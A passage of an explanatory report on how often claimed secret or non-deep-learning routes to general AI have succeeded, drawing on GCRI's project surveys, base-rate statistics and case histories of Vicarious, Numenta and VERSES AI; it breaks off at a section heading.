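# The track record of claimed secret paradigms beyond deep learning

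## What is a claim of a secret route to general AI, and how can it be judged?

For decades, companies and research groups have publicly claimed to have a promising route to general AI, meaning AI able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level, without giving enough detail for outsiders to check or repeat it. These statements are *undisclosed claims*. Many of the groups also say that their method departs from deep learning, the technique behind every leading AI system of 2026. How often these claims come true matters to forecasters and regulators, because an unknown route that needed little computing power would upset predictions of steady progress and could fall outside laws that cover only models trained with more than a set amount of it.

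A company that works in secret counts as a case only if it also claims a route to general AI. The start-up TypeSafe, which came out of stealth (working without publicity) in September 2026, does not qualify. Its founder is a co-inventor of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic* (Daws, 2026), but its product automates programmatic decisions, a much narrower aim than general AI.

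The ambition in such a claim is harder to define than the secrecy, because researchers do not agree on what general AI (often AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, weights each at 10%, and tests for them with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both. Unless a claimant names a test of this kind, outsiders have no standard for judging whether a promise of "human-level AI" has been met.

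### Deep learning in brief

Deep learning is the training of neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units loosely inspired by brain cells. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer before it by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output on an example with the desired output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that after many examples, the early layers of an image network may pick out edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers pick out faces or objects. The network learns to do this from the examples, without a programmer writing rules for it.

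Symbolic AI, unlike deep learning, relies on explicit rules, logic and facts that people write in a formal language. A program then derives conclusions from them. Deep learning has since replaced this approach for many tasks.

Most leading models today use a network design called the *transformer*, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Its characteristic component, attention, calculates how relevant the other pieces of the input are to each piece and blends in their information accordingly. Because standard attention compares pieces pair by pair, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part of the computation, and much recent engineering aims to avoid that increase. A *large language model* (LLM) is a deep-learning system, usually a transformer, that developers first train to predict text and then refine by other methods. Transformers can also process other kinds of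 data. According to Google's model card *Gemma 4 31B*, one model in the Gemma 4 family feeds raw image patches and audio directly into a single transformer.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a law-firm summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in parallel for weeks or months.

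### What counts as a new paradigm

A paradigm here means a basic way of building AI, such as deep learning or symbolic AI. An improvement changes something within a paradigm without replacing the basic method. A workable test is whether the system still consists of a many-layered network trained by adjusting its weights to reduce error. If it does, it belongs to deep learning, even if the rest of it looks unfamiliar.

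The phrase "new paradigm" is ordinarily used far more loosely. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander listed the landmark discoveries that led to modern LLMs in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The list runs from neural networks in the 1950s and networks of several layers in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. These changes differ greatly in size. The chatbots of 2022 were still transformers, with an added training step that rewards the answers people prefer. A method that rejected the first entry would have to do without neural networks altogether.

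Alexander treats the list as an evolutionary tree, which is also the basis for an estimate of how long the next branch might take to appear. He asks which common ancestor general AI and today's LLMs will share. Even prominent skeptics of LLMs place that ancestor fairly late. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the first general AI may come from within deep learning, though not from LLMs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks general AI will very likely involve neural networks, because the human brain is one. That argument supports neural networks in a broad sense better than it supports deep learning, since brains resemble trained networks only loosely, and Alexander concedes that the analogy is inexact.

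Recent models show how much engineers can alter without leaving the paradigm:

- **Changes to the parts.** *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model with 314 billion parameters, sets out a modified form of attention and layers split into 384 small "expert" networks, of which only eight work on any given piece of text. The model is still a stack of repeated transformer blocks.
- **Replacement of most attention layers.** Kimi Linear, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, worked best with three layers of a cheaper, recurrent kind for every full attention layer, according to the review of earlier work in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026). Recurrent layers carry a running summary of the text forward and so avoid comparing every pair of pieces.
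- **A different way of writing.** DiffusionGemma produces text in parallel blocks of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), where an ordinary LLM writes one token after another. It nonetheless builds on the transformer design of Gemma 4, as NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* makes clear.
- **No transformer at all.** In August 2026 the company Accelerated Understanding announced what AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) called "a different type of AI model". A Chinese account of the same launch, 凤凰网's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), identifies the technique as neural operators, which predict how physical quantities change over space and time. Neural operators are not transformers, but they are neural networks, and developers train them by deep learning.

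An announcement of "a new kind of AI" may thus refer to anything from a rearranged layer to a system with no neural network. Before asking whether such a claim is true, a reader has to know whether the group says it has abandoned LLMs, transformers, deep learning or neural networks.

### The yardstick in December 2026

Every leading general AI system of December 2026 is based on deep learning, and nearly all are based on the transformer. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalog of language-model designs by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, had 102 entries in September. At least one of them, the recurrent network xLSTM, does not use the transformer, but it is also a deep-learning model. His earlier survey of alternatives, *Beyond Standard LLMs*, still described transformer-based models as the state of the art for text and code.

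A claimed alternative to deep learning has to match models that are improving quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days models with downloadable weights took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On December 3 the lag was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Several developers can therefore reach the leading models' earlier scores within months using known methods. A secret method that reached last year's level of ability would not have surpassed deep learning, though it would interest researchers, particularly if it needed little compute.

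### Four grades of disclosure

People who study open models treat openness as a matter of degree. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, credits a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman with arguing for a gradient instead of a simple split between open and closed. Claims about new paradigms need their own gradient of openness, because they concern the method as well as the finished model.

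| Grade | What the group makes public | What outsiders can do with it |
|--|--|--|
| Bare claim | The announcement and nothing else | Judge the people who make it |
| Results only | Scores, demonstrations or a product, without the method | Measure performance if they get access; otherwise take the group's word |
| Small-scale method | A method, with evidence only from small problems | Repeat the small tests and guess at the rest |
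| Full publication | A method in enough detail to rebuild at the scale of the claim | Repeat it, refute it or improve on it |

"Results only" covers both a video of a successful demonstration and a commercial model that millions of people use every day. The two differ in who controls the test. If outsiders can choose the questions, they can learn a great deal about a system whose design they have never seen.

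Results on small problems are weaker evidence than they may appear. *Does the Mixer Matter?* reports experiments on tiny two-language models and limits its conclusions to a single training recipe, because earlier research found that modifications to transformers often fail to carry over from one implementation to another. Results also depend on which model is used for comparison. The same paper cites work on looped transformers, which run text through the same layers several times. These beat ordinary transformers with the same number of weights, but they close only about 34–50% of the gap to an ordinary transformer that uses the same amount of computation. A group could truthfully advertise only the favorable comparison.

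Full publication is a demanding standard that the leading developers seldom meet for their own products. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. By that distinction, most "open" models are only partly open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found none that came with the full data recipe. A claim about a paradigm can be held to a somewhat lower standard. Outsiders need enough information to build a system of the same kind and test whether it performs as promised, and they can often do that with their own data.

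### Why groups keep their methods secret

Secrecy by itself is poor evidence of bad faith, since even successful laboratories withhold so much. Competition is the most obvious honest motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A rival can copy a published idea at almost no cost. The report accepts that some limits on disclosure are necessary to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, but notes that they make independent study harder.

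Patents also give companies a temporary reason for secrecy. In many countries, an inventor who publishes before filing an application loses the right to a patent. However, patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after the first filing. A company seeking a patent can therefore justify staying silent for a year or two, but hardly for ten years.

Fear of misuse is the hardest motive for secrecy to assess from outside. After developers release a model's weights, they cannot recall them, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. If someone did find a way to build general AI on modest hardware, publishing it would make it available to criminals and hostile governments, so a conscientious discoverer might well stay quiet. But a group that had discovered nothing could give the same explanation. Secrecy can also keep outsiders, including investors, from finding out that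 a method does not exist, that a demonstration worked once in fifty attempts, or that a system is an ordinary language model under a new name.

A group can partly avoid this problem by letting independent examiners question its system without showing them how it works. The honest motives for withholding a method are much weaker reasons to refuse such a test. Rivals can train their own model on another model's answers, but a short examination under a confidentiality agreement reveals little. A group that refuses even this, year after year, has given no good reason to believe its claim.

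### Four outcomes

A claim has *proved out* if the method later matched or beat the best deep-learning systems of its day on broad tasks, as shown by outsiders or by wide use. The method was *absorbed* if it fell short of that but developers adopted it as one component of deep-learning systems. It is *useful in a niche* if it has a lasting place in narrower work, such as scheduling or simulating physical processes. The remaining claims are *abandoned or still unresolved*. If a claim fits more than one description, the most favorable one that the evidence supports should apply.

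Claims in the last category have not necessarily failed. A group may run out of money before it can test its idea at scale, be too young to have results, or have released results that nobody has checked. A claim can also be only partly confirmed, as happened with Subquadratic, a start-up that works on attention that needs less computation for long texts. It launched its SubQ model in May 2026 with an advertised capacity of twelve million tokens. Tests by the firm Appen in mid-June confirmed part of the promised savings, but as of June 20 no one had measured the twelve-million-token capacity, according to Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026). Subquadratic's claim concerns an improvement within deep learning, but larger claims can also remain partly confirmed, and a decisive test of them costs more.

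The success rate of such claims depends on how open cases are counted. Suppose that of ten claims, one has proved correct, five have ended in some other definite way, and four remain open. Counting the open claims as failures gives a success rate of one in ten, and leaving them out gives one in six.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company, Tarnwell Logic, announces in 2018 that its rule-based "reasoning core" will reach human-level intelligence within five years. It publishes nothing else, so the entry for its claim is *bare claim, unresolved*. In 2020 Tarnwell reports that the core solves 95% of the company's own set of logic puzzles. Disclosure rises to *results only*, but the outcome stays *unresolved* because no outsider chose the puzzles or ran the test. Two years later a paper describes the method and applies it to planning problems of up to twenty steps. The entry becomes *small-scale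 method, unresolved*.

By 2025 Tarnwell has stopped mentioning human-level intelligence, and three airlines use its software to check crew schedules. The final entry is *small-scale method, useful in a niche*. The company may be thriving, but the entry is about its 2018 claim, which was not borne out.

The outcome would be harder to code if Tarnwell had joined its core to a large language model and the combination had matched the best systems in the world. Tarnwell would credit the core, while skeptics would credit the language model. Researchers could settle the matter with an *ablation*, a test in which they remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. If the combination did nearly as well without the core, deep learning would deserve the credit. If performance collapsed without the core but held up with a much weaker language model, Tarnwell would have a strong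 case that its claim had proved out.

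## How many past projects found a route outside deep learning?

The most complete public list of attempts at general AI from before the current boom contains 62 projects that were not clearly using deep learning. By December 2026, none had succeeded. If future projects resemble them, probably fewer than about one in twenty will succeed. For the projects that disclosed least, the upper limit is higher, about one in seven, because there were fewer of them.

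A list like this is a fair test only if its compilers did not know the outcomes. In hindsight, people tend to remember the eventual winners and the famous failures, and forget the companies that quietly closed. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organization, compiled its lists in 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Its researchers were studying ethics, risk and policy, and did not try to judge which methods would work.

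### How GCRI found the projects

Seth Baum, GCRI's executive director, carried out the 2017 survey, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. He went through eleven technical survey papers, eight years of the field's main journal, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists, and searched the web. He found 45 projects in 30 countries.

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search three years later and extended it to the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub, and suggestions from readers. It found 72 active projects across 37 countries.

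Most of that increase came from better searching. Of the 72 projects, 39 had not been on the 2017 list, but 24 of those 39 had already been active in 2017. In hindsight, at least 70 projects were active in 2017, and 57 of them were still active in 2020, by which time 15 new ones had started. Nearly all the projects Baum had missed were small.

A group counted as active in 2020 if it had worked toward general AI, human-level AI or superintelligence at some point in the previous three years and had shown some visible sign of activity, such as a blog post or an updated website. It did not have to show progress, since the real work might be private. A group that disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020, and Uber AI Labs is on the list even though Uber closed it in 2020. The apparent survival rate of 57 in 70, or 81%, is therefore too high.

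Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build general AI. There were too many of the excluded groups to examine individually, and they would have far outnumbered the rest. As a result, the list overrepresents alternatives to deep learning and cannot show how often deep-learning projects in general succeed.

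About half the groups shared code. Thirty-three published code online, though not always for the whole system. Five others supplied it on request, and 34 offered none.

A separate appendix lists 39 more groups that claimed to focus on general AI but showed little sign of working on it. The entries include a checkers program and a code library for handling dates and times, both of which their creators had tagged as general AI on GitHub. Three companies, in biotechnology, investment and computing, described themselves on Crunchbase in very similar phrases about "cognitive computing" and general AI, and none had a working website. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that some groups may have used the term to attract attention. Counting these 39 as failures would make the record of alternatives look worse by including projects, such as the checkers program, that were not attempts at general AI.

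### The 72 projects by approach

The table below classifies the projects by method, which GCRI did not do. It draws on the descriptions in the 2020 appendices and on *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021), which sorts many of the same projects by tradition. Hiroshi Yamakawa leads one of the projects, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo.

| Approach | Projects | Of which offered no code | Examples |
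|--|--|--|--|
| Deep learning or mainstream machine learning | 10 | 5 | DeepMind, OpenAI, Tencent AI Lab |
| Symbolic AI and cognitive architectures | 11 | 2 | Soar, Cyc, NARS |
| Brain-inspired AI and brain simulation | 16 | 5 | Numenta's HTM, Vicarious, Blue Brain |
| Some other stated method | 12 | 5 | AIXI, WILLIAM, SingularityNET |
| Method unclear | 23 | 17 | Susaro, Nigel, Monad |
| **Total** | **72** | **34** | |

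A *cognitive architecture* is a design for a whole mind, with components for functions such as memory, attention and choosing actions. John Laird's group at the University of Michigan leads work on Soar, a cognitive architecture that dates from 1981. Pei Wang at Temple University leads work on NARS, a reasoning system that draws tentative conclusions from experience, on the assumption that its knowledge and resources will always be insufficient.

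The projects in the "other" row took a mixture of approaches. AIXI is a mathematical scheme for searching all algorithms for the best one. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, proved that it would find the most intelligent AI if it had infinite computing power, and researchers have since programmed approximate versions. The Ukrainian project WILLIAM pursued general AI through data compression, on the theory that a program able to find the shortest description of its data has found the patterns in it. SingularityNET set out to link many separate AI programs through a blockchain-based market.

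The largest row contains projects whose descriptions state an ambition but give little other detail. Susaro, a company led by Richard Loosemore, called its approach "a radical departure from conventional AI", but its GitHub page contained no code. Three-quarters of the projects in this row offered no code, compared with about a third of projects in the other rows. These projects most closely resemble the secret paradigm claims this report examines. They are also the hardest to classify, because some may have been using deep learning.

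A few other placements are debatable. Uber AI Labs grew out of a start-up that Gary Marcus had co-founded, based on ideas for learning from less data than deep learning needs, so it could have gone in a different row. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative is also a hybrid. Yamakawa proposes to build machine-learning modules for the parts of the brain and connect them as the brain does. If those modules were deep networks, the result would be an unusual deep-learning system. Moving two or three such projects would hardly change the totals.

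### What became of them

By 2020, 12 of the 45 projects on the original list had become inactive, as had one that GCRI discovered later. Several stopped because one person left. SNePS, a symbolic project with publications going back to 1969, ended when its leaders retired. MicroPsi became inactive after Joscha Bach left Harvard for a company.

One of the inactive groups, a small Hong Kong company called Real AI, worked on deep learning because it expected the technique to scale up to general AI. Since deep learning succeeded, the company's disappearance shows that a project can fail for reasons unrelated to its idea.

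For the 62 projects outside the deep-learning row, the evidence after 2020 is thin:

- **Five are well documented.** Vicarious, Numenta, Cyc, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project all left long public records, and none produced a general system to rival the leading models.
- **Four show later activity.** *AGI Projects Survey* (2025), an online list, describes a rewritten version of the cognitive architecture OpenCog as under active development, with pilot modules in testing, and also includes SingularityNET. Yamakawa was still refining a method for designing brain-like software in 2021. Wang was still updating an online introduction to the field in February 2026.
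- **One had closed before the 2020 survey.** Brain2Bot, a company in Nevada that hoped to give machines intuition and emotion, operated from 2015 to 2019.
- **The other 52 remain untraced.** They may have shut down, changed direction or carried on out of view.

An untraced project may have found a niche or contributed ideas to other systems. But it very probably did not find a route outside deep learning, because a success that large would have left public evidence. The number of successes is therefore much more certain than the fate of any particular project.

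A few groups also set target dates. In a 2011 interview, Wang suggested that NARS might reach human-level AI by 2021. ORBAI, a company founded in 2018, intended to reach general AI by 2025. Neither project produced such a system by its date. In 2016, the company Kimera claimed to have general AI already, presenting its assistant Nigel as "the first commercially deployable artificial general intelligence technology". Observers compared Nigel to Siri and Alexa. Other deadlines have not passed yet. Yamakawa's initiative, for example, was aiming for around 2030.

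Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that the ambitious early projects to build a thinking machine all failed to reach that goal, but Wang still works on the problem.

### The base rate

A *base rate* is the share of past cases of a kind that turned out a certain way. Here it is 0 out of 62, but the chance of success may still be above zero. A method that works once in a hundred tries would have about a 54% chance of producing no successes in 62 attempts.

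When every project in a sample has failed, statisticians can still put an upper bound on the true success rate. If each project independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper 95% bound. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 62 projects, the rule gives 4.8%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than about 5%.

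The bound depends on which projects belong in the count:

| Projects counted | Number | Successes | Upper 95% bound (3/*n*) |
|--|--|--|--|
| All those not clearly using deep learning | 62 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Only those with a stated method outside deep learning | 39 | 0 | 7.7% |
| Those of the 62 that offered no code | 29 | 0 | 10.3% |
| Those that offered no code and had no research papers or conference work in their entries | 22 | 0 | 13.6% |

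The bottom row best matches an undisclosed claim. The 29 projects without code include some that were fairly open, such as the Icelandic project AERA, which explained its method in a paper but released no code. Removing seven projects of this kind leaves 22.

The upper bound rises down the table because the lower rows have fewer cases, and with fewer failures, higher success rates remain plausible. This doesn't show that secretive projects are more likely to succeed, and the 13.6% ceiling would make a poor forecast. Laplace's rule, a common way to get a single estimate, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives 1 in 64, or 1.6%, for the full group and 1 in 24, or 4.2%, for the group of 22. Both estimates depend heavily on the imaginary success because the record contains no real ones.

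### How far to trust the calculation

The weakest assumption is that the projects were independent. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET. Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. ANSNA was a variation on NARS, and Sigma's leader had earlier helped lead Soar. The 62 projects include at least eight such pairs. Counting each pair as one project leaves 54 and raises the bound only slightly, to 5.6%.

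Shared ideas are a bigger problem than shared staff. If the 62 projects tested only three basic ideas, and each idea either works or does not, there would have been only three trials, and the exact 95% bound would be 63%. The calculation is therefore useful for judging the next project that resembles these, but it provides very little evidence about whether any route outside deep learning exists. A forecaster can use the low figure for a new start-up with a familiar brain-inspired pitch, but has much less to go on when assessing a truly new idea.

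Some of these projects may not have had enough time. GCRI finished collecting its data only about six years ago, which is a short time for a company founded in 2018. Neural networks date from the 1950s, and a survey of them in 1990 would have found no general system either. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for older projects such as Soar, which has had 45 years, and Cyc, which has had 42 since it began in 1984.

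Many of the projects never claimed to have a method ready to build. ACT-R, at Carnegie Mellon University, is primarily a theory of how people think, and Blue Brain set out to simulate a mouse brain. Big Mother, a British nonprofit, allowed for 50 to 100 years of work. Counting such efforts as failed claims would be unfair and would make the bound look tighter than it is. Kimera and a few others announced that they already had general AI, but there are too few to support a useful percentage.

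GCRI also relied on public information and searched mainly in English. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no website until later, perhaps because they were working in stealth. From this, Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that about six more might be hidden in 2020. Any hidden projects that have since failed belong in the count and would lower the bound. But any that are still hidden might be better than those on the list, since a group with a real discovery has more reason to stay quiet. The surveys can't rule that out, though such a group would have had to keep its success secret through several years of enormous investment in AI companies.

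### The two projects that did reach the frontier

DeepMind and OpenAI were on the 2020 list, and both reached the frontier through deep learning. They also appear on Anthony Aguirre's more recent list of companies that have explicitly said they intend to develop general AI, along with Anthropic, which was founded after GCRI's survey.

Two of the ten projects in the deep-learning row succeeded, and none of the other 62 did. If the two successes had fallen at random among the 72 projects, the chance of both being in that row would have been about 1.8%. This is suggestive evidence that the method mattered.

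Project size could explain much of the same pattern. Fitzgerald and colleagues rated only four projects as large, meaning roughly 50 or more full-time staff: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. About 50 of the 62 alternatives were in the two smallest categories, meaning at most about 15 people, and some were one person's hobby. Whatever the merits of their ideas, most of these projects lacked the means to train or test a system at the scale of a leading model.

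A lack of money was not always the obstacle. The European Commission committed about $1 billion over ten years to the Human Brain Project, as much as Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. However, the European money supported neuroscience and medical research at some 140 institutions, so even these two investments do not allow a clean comparison of two routes to general AI.

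## What became of the brain-inspired companies?

Sixteen of the 62 alternatives on GCRI's 2020 list were modeled on the brain. Two of them, Vicarious and Numenta, have records long enough to trace from first claim to outcome. So does VERSES AI, which announced a route to general AI in 2023 and gave up AI research in 2026. All three eventually published methods that differ from ordinary deep learning and work on small tasks, but none came close to general AI.

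### Vicarious

Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in 2010, hoping to reach human-level AI by first building a vision system that worked like the brain's. Good Ventures, the investment firm of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, led a $15 million investment in 2012. Vicarious did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*.

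Vicarious gave its first public demonstration in October 2013, announcing that its algorithms could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from programs, with success rates of up to 90% (Vicarious, 2013). Researchers consider a CAPTCHA scheme broken once a program can solve 1% of its puzzles. Phoenix said the software also needed only "relatively minuscule amounts of data and computing power" (WeLiveSecurity, *Artificial intelligence firm claims to have cracked captchas*, 2013).

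Vicarious had not submitted a paper on its method to a journal, as BusinessTech's *Start-up AI cracks CAPTCHA code reading* (2013) noted, so outsiders had its results but no description of how it got them. Yann LeCun told Scientific American that many other groups had brain-inspired vision systems and had published benchmark scores that anyone could compare. Popular Science's *CAPTCHA is Dead, But the AI Winter Lives On* suggested that recognizing household objects or reading X-rays would have been a more impressive use of machine perception than solving CAPTCHAs.

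Vicarious published the method four years later, in the journal *Science*. The *recursive cortical network* (RCN) is a generative model, which means that it represents how an image comes about. It recognizes a letter by finding the combination of causes that best accounts for the pixels, and it treats shape and surface as separate causes:

- **Shape.** The lowest level detects short edges at different angles. Higher levels combine the edges into corners and curves, and then into whole letters. Each part can shift a little from its usual position. Links between neighboring parts make them shift together, so a letter can bend without its outline breaking.
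- **Surface.** Another component represents color and texture in small patches. It assumes that neighboring patches look alike unless an outline runs between them.

Because of this separation, RCN represents a striped "A" and a black "A" as the same shape, even if it was never trained on stripes. An ordinary deep network usually needs many examples to learn that color doesn't matter and that letters can stretch. RCN's designers built in both facts, so the network needed only a few examples of each letter. To read crowded text, it first proposes candidate letters and then looks for the set that best explains the whole image, which keeps it from counting the same stroke as evidence for two letters.

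RCN matched or beat leading deep-learning methods with about 5,000 times fewer training images, according to Science Friday's *Could This AI Mean the Death of CAPTCHA*. HTML Goodies' *AI Solves CAPTCHA Tests* reported that it solved four CAPTCHA systems with more than 50% accuracy. This is compatible with the 2013 announcement's "up to 90%", which describes the best case, but readers could easily have expected more.

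Deep learning had already solved the same problem. In 2014, Google researchers reported that a deep network could read the hardest category of the company's CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy, after training on a much larger set of images. Vicarious's achievement was needing so little data, but much of that advantage came from built-in knowledge about outlines and surfaces, which would help little with language or mathematics.

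Vicarious shifted its business toward robots. After the CAPTCHA announcement, it raised $40 million from investors including Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel, according to Vicarious (2020). *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty* (2020), a news item about a later $50 million round that Vicarious reposted, called it a "robotics-focused" start-up. By 2022 it was selling robots as a service to automate tasks too varied for traditional automation, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022).

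Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought Vicarious in April 2022. Vicarious had raised about $250 million by then, and the companies did not disclose the price, according to The American Bazaar. Phoenix and a team of engineers joined Intrinsic, while George and a smaller team went to DeepMind's research division, Intrinsic announced. In 2026 Intrinsic moved into Google, where it will use Gemini models, so what remained of Vicarious is now part of one of the leading developers of deep learning.

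Vicarious found a niche as a company, but it is less clear that its method, RCN, did. Neither the sale announcement nor the company's description of its service mentions RCN, and a robotics firm can use whatever vision software works best. The 2013 claim about CAPTCHAs held up. The larger claim, that the same approach would lead to human-level AI, belongs under *abandoned or still unresolved*, because the company no longer exists but the 2028 date it set has not passed.

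### Numenta

Before starting Vicarious, George was chief technology officer of Numenta, which he founded with Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, as The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* notes. Hawkins and Dubinsky had previously run the handheld-computer companies Palm and Handspring. Numenta was far more open than Vicarious. Hawkins set out the basic theory in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, a year before the company started. He argued that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses much the same circuit everywhere to learn sequences and predict what comes next.

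Numenta called its version of this circuit *hierarchical temporal memory* (HTM). In its later form, it works as follows:

1. The system converts each input into a long string of bits, of which only about 2% are on. Similar inputs share many of the same active bits.
2. Each bit corresponds to a small column of artificial cells. The choice of active cell within the column records the context, so the system represents the letter C differently after "AB" than after "XB".
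3. A cell that recognizes the pattern of recent activity enters a predictive state. If the expected input arrives, the predicted cells fire and suppress their neighbors. If no cell in a column predicted the input, all of the column's cells fire, which signals surprise.
4. The system strengthens the connections behind correct predictions and weakens those behind incorrect ones.

These updates are local and continuous, unlike the corrections in deep learning, which start from an error at the network's output.

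The surprise signal had a commercial use in spotting unusual behavior in data streams, such as signs that a server is about to fail. Numenta released its code in 2013 and published a benchmark for this task in 2015, on which its own detector came first. The result is hard to interpret because Numenta designed the test. The computer scientists Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later argued that many examples in popular benchmarks of this kind, including Numenta's, were mislabeled or too easy.

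HTM did not grow into a general system, though Yamakawa describes part of this line of research as passing to Vicarious. Numenta moved on to a broader theory, which Hawkins presented in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. According to this theory, each of the neocortex's many thousands of columns learns its own models of whole objects by storing what it senses together with where on the object it sensed it.

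Touching a coffee cup in the dark is an example of how this might work. One fingertip feels a curved edge, which could belong to a cup, a bowl or a can. If the finger moves and finds a handle in the right place, only the cup still fits. With several fingers, each column can rule out some possibilities and compare the rest with those of the other columns. This "voting" can identify the cup in a single grasp.

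Numenta's researchers tested their theory's central idea, that learning depends on movement and location, in simulations and then in an open-source program called Monty. Monty recognizes household objects and their orientation by moving a sensor over them, which is a fair test of the idea. But recognizing a few dozen objects is much narrower than the tasks deep-learning systems perform.

Numenta's commercial work moved closer to deep learning. The company took the principle that few cells should be active at once and applied it to ordinary neural networks. In 2020 it reported a speedup of more than 50 times on a small speech-recognition network running on specialized chips, and it later sold software for running language models on standard processors. Research on the Thousand Brains theory passed to an independent nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, in 2025.

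HTM is *useful in a niche*, detecting anomalies. The claim for the Thousand Brains theory is still unresolved, but it is no longer secret, since outsiders can read the papers, run Monty and test it on their own tasks.

### VERSES and the "assist" clause

On December 19, 2023, VERSES AI published a full-page letter in *The New York Times* titled *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*. In a part of its charter often called the "assist" clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building general AI before OpenAI does. VERSES AI's chief executive, Gabriel René, wrote in the letter that his company qualified.

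René cited a "significant internal breakthrough" in active inference, a neuroscience theory developed by VERSES's chief scientist, Karl Friston. The letter described agents "matching and often surpassing" the best deep-learning systems with far less data. A press release from the same day, VERSES AI's *VERSES Identifies New Path to AGI and Extends Invitation to OpenAI* (2023), said only that the agents "may soon be able to" do so. Neither document gave scores or described the new method, although the company promised validation tests in the coming months.

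The letter also left out an important part of the clause, the charter's example of when the promise might apply. *VERSES Declares Path to AGI, Now What?*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, quotes that example: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". VERSES gave no odds or date and wrote that it was still in the early stages of development, so on the evidence it offered, it did not meet the condition.

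Users on the forum disagreed about what OpenAI should do. One argued that a company close to general AI would show a product instead of buying an advertisement. Another thought Friston's reputation justified at least an hour's meeting to examine the evidence, and a third worried about the precedent. To its credit, VERSES had asked OpenAI to evaluate its work. OpenAI continued building its own models.

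### How active inference works

In active inference, an agent acts to reduce the mismatch between its model of the world and what it senses. It repeats a cycle of steps:

1. **Predict.** The agent uses its model of hidden causes, such as the position and speed of a ball, to predict what it will sense next.
2. **Update.** It compares the prediction with what it senses and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier probability of each explanation by how well that explanation predicted the evidence. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that a ball will bounce off a wall and 30% sure that it will pass through. It then sees something nine times as likely if the ball passes through. The second explanation rises to about 79%.
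3. **Imagine.** The agent simulates several sequences of actions.
4. **Choose.** It scores each sequence by adding the reward it expects to the information it expects to gain, and carries out the best one.

The formal name for the score in the last step is *expected free energy*, which the agent tries to minimize. For a plan π, it is

G(π) = −Σ (expected utility + expected information gain),

summed over the steps of the plan. The information term makes the agent curious. If one action promises 0.6 units of reward and 0.1 of information, and another promises 0.4 and 0.5, the agent takes the second, because 0.9 beats 0.7. Once it has learned what the second action can teach it, the information term shrinks and the first action wins.

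The second step is difficult because an agent that updates its beliefs exactly has to consider every combination of hidden causes. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. Researchers therefore use approximations, which minimize a related quantity called *variational free energy*. In its letter, VERSES described its breakthrough as a solution to this "tractability problem", so the test of that claim was whether its agents could handle large, messy problems.

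### Mastermind and Atari

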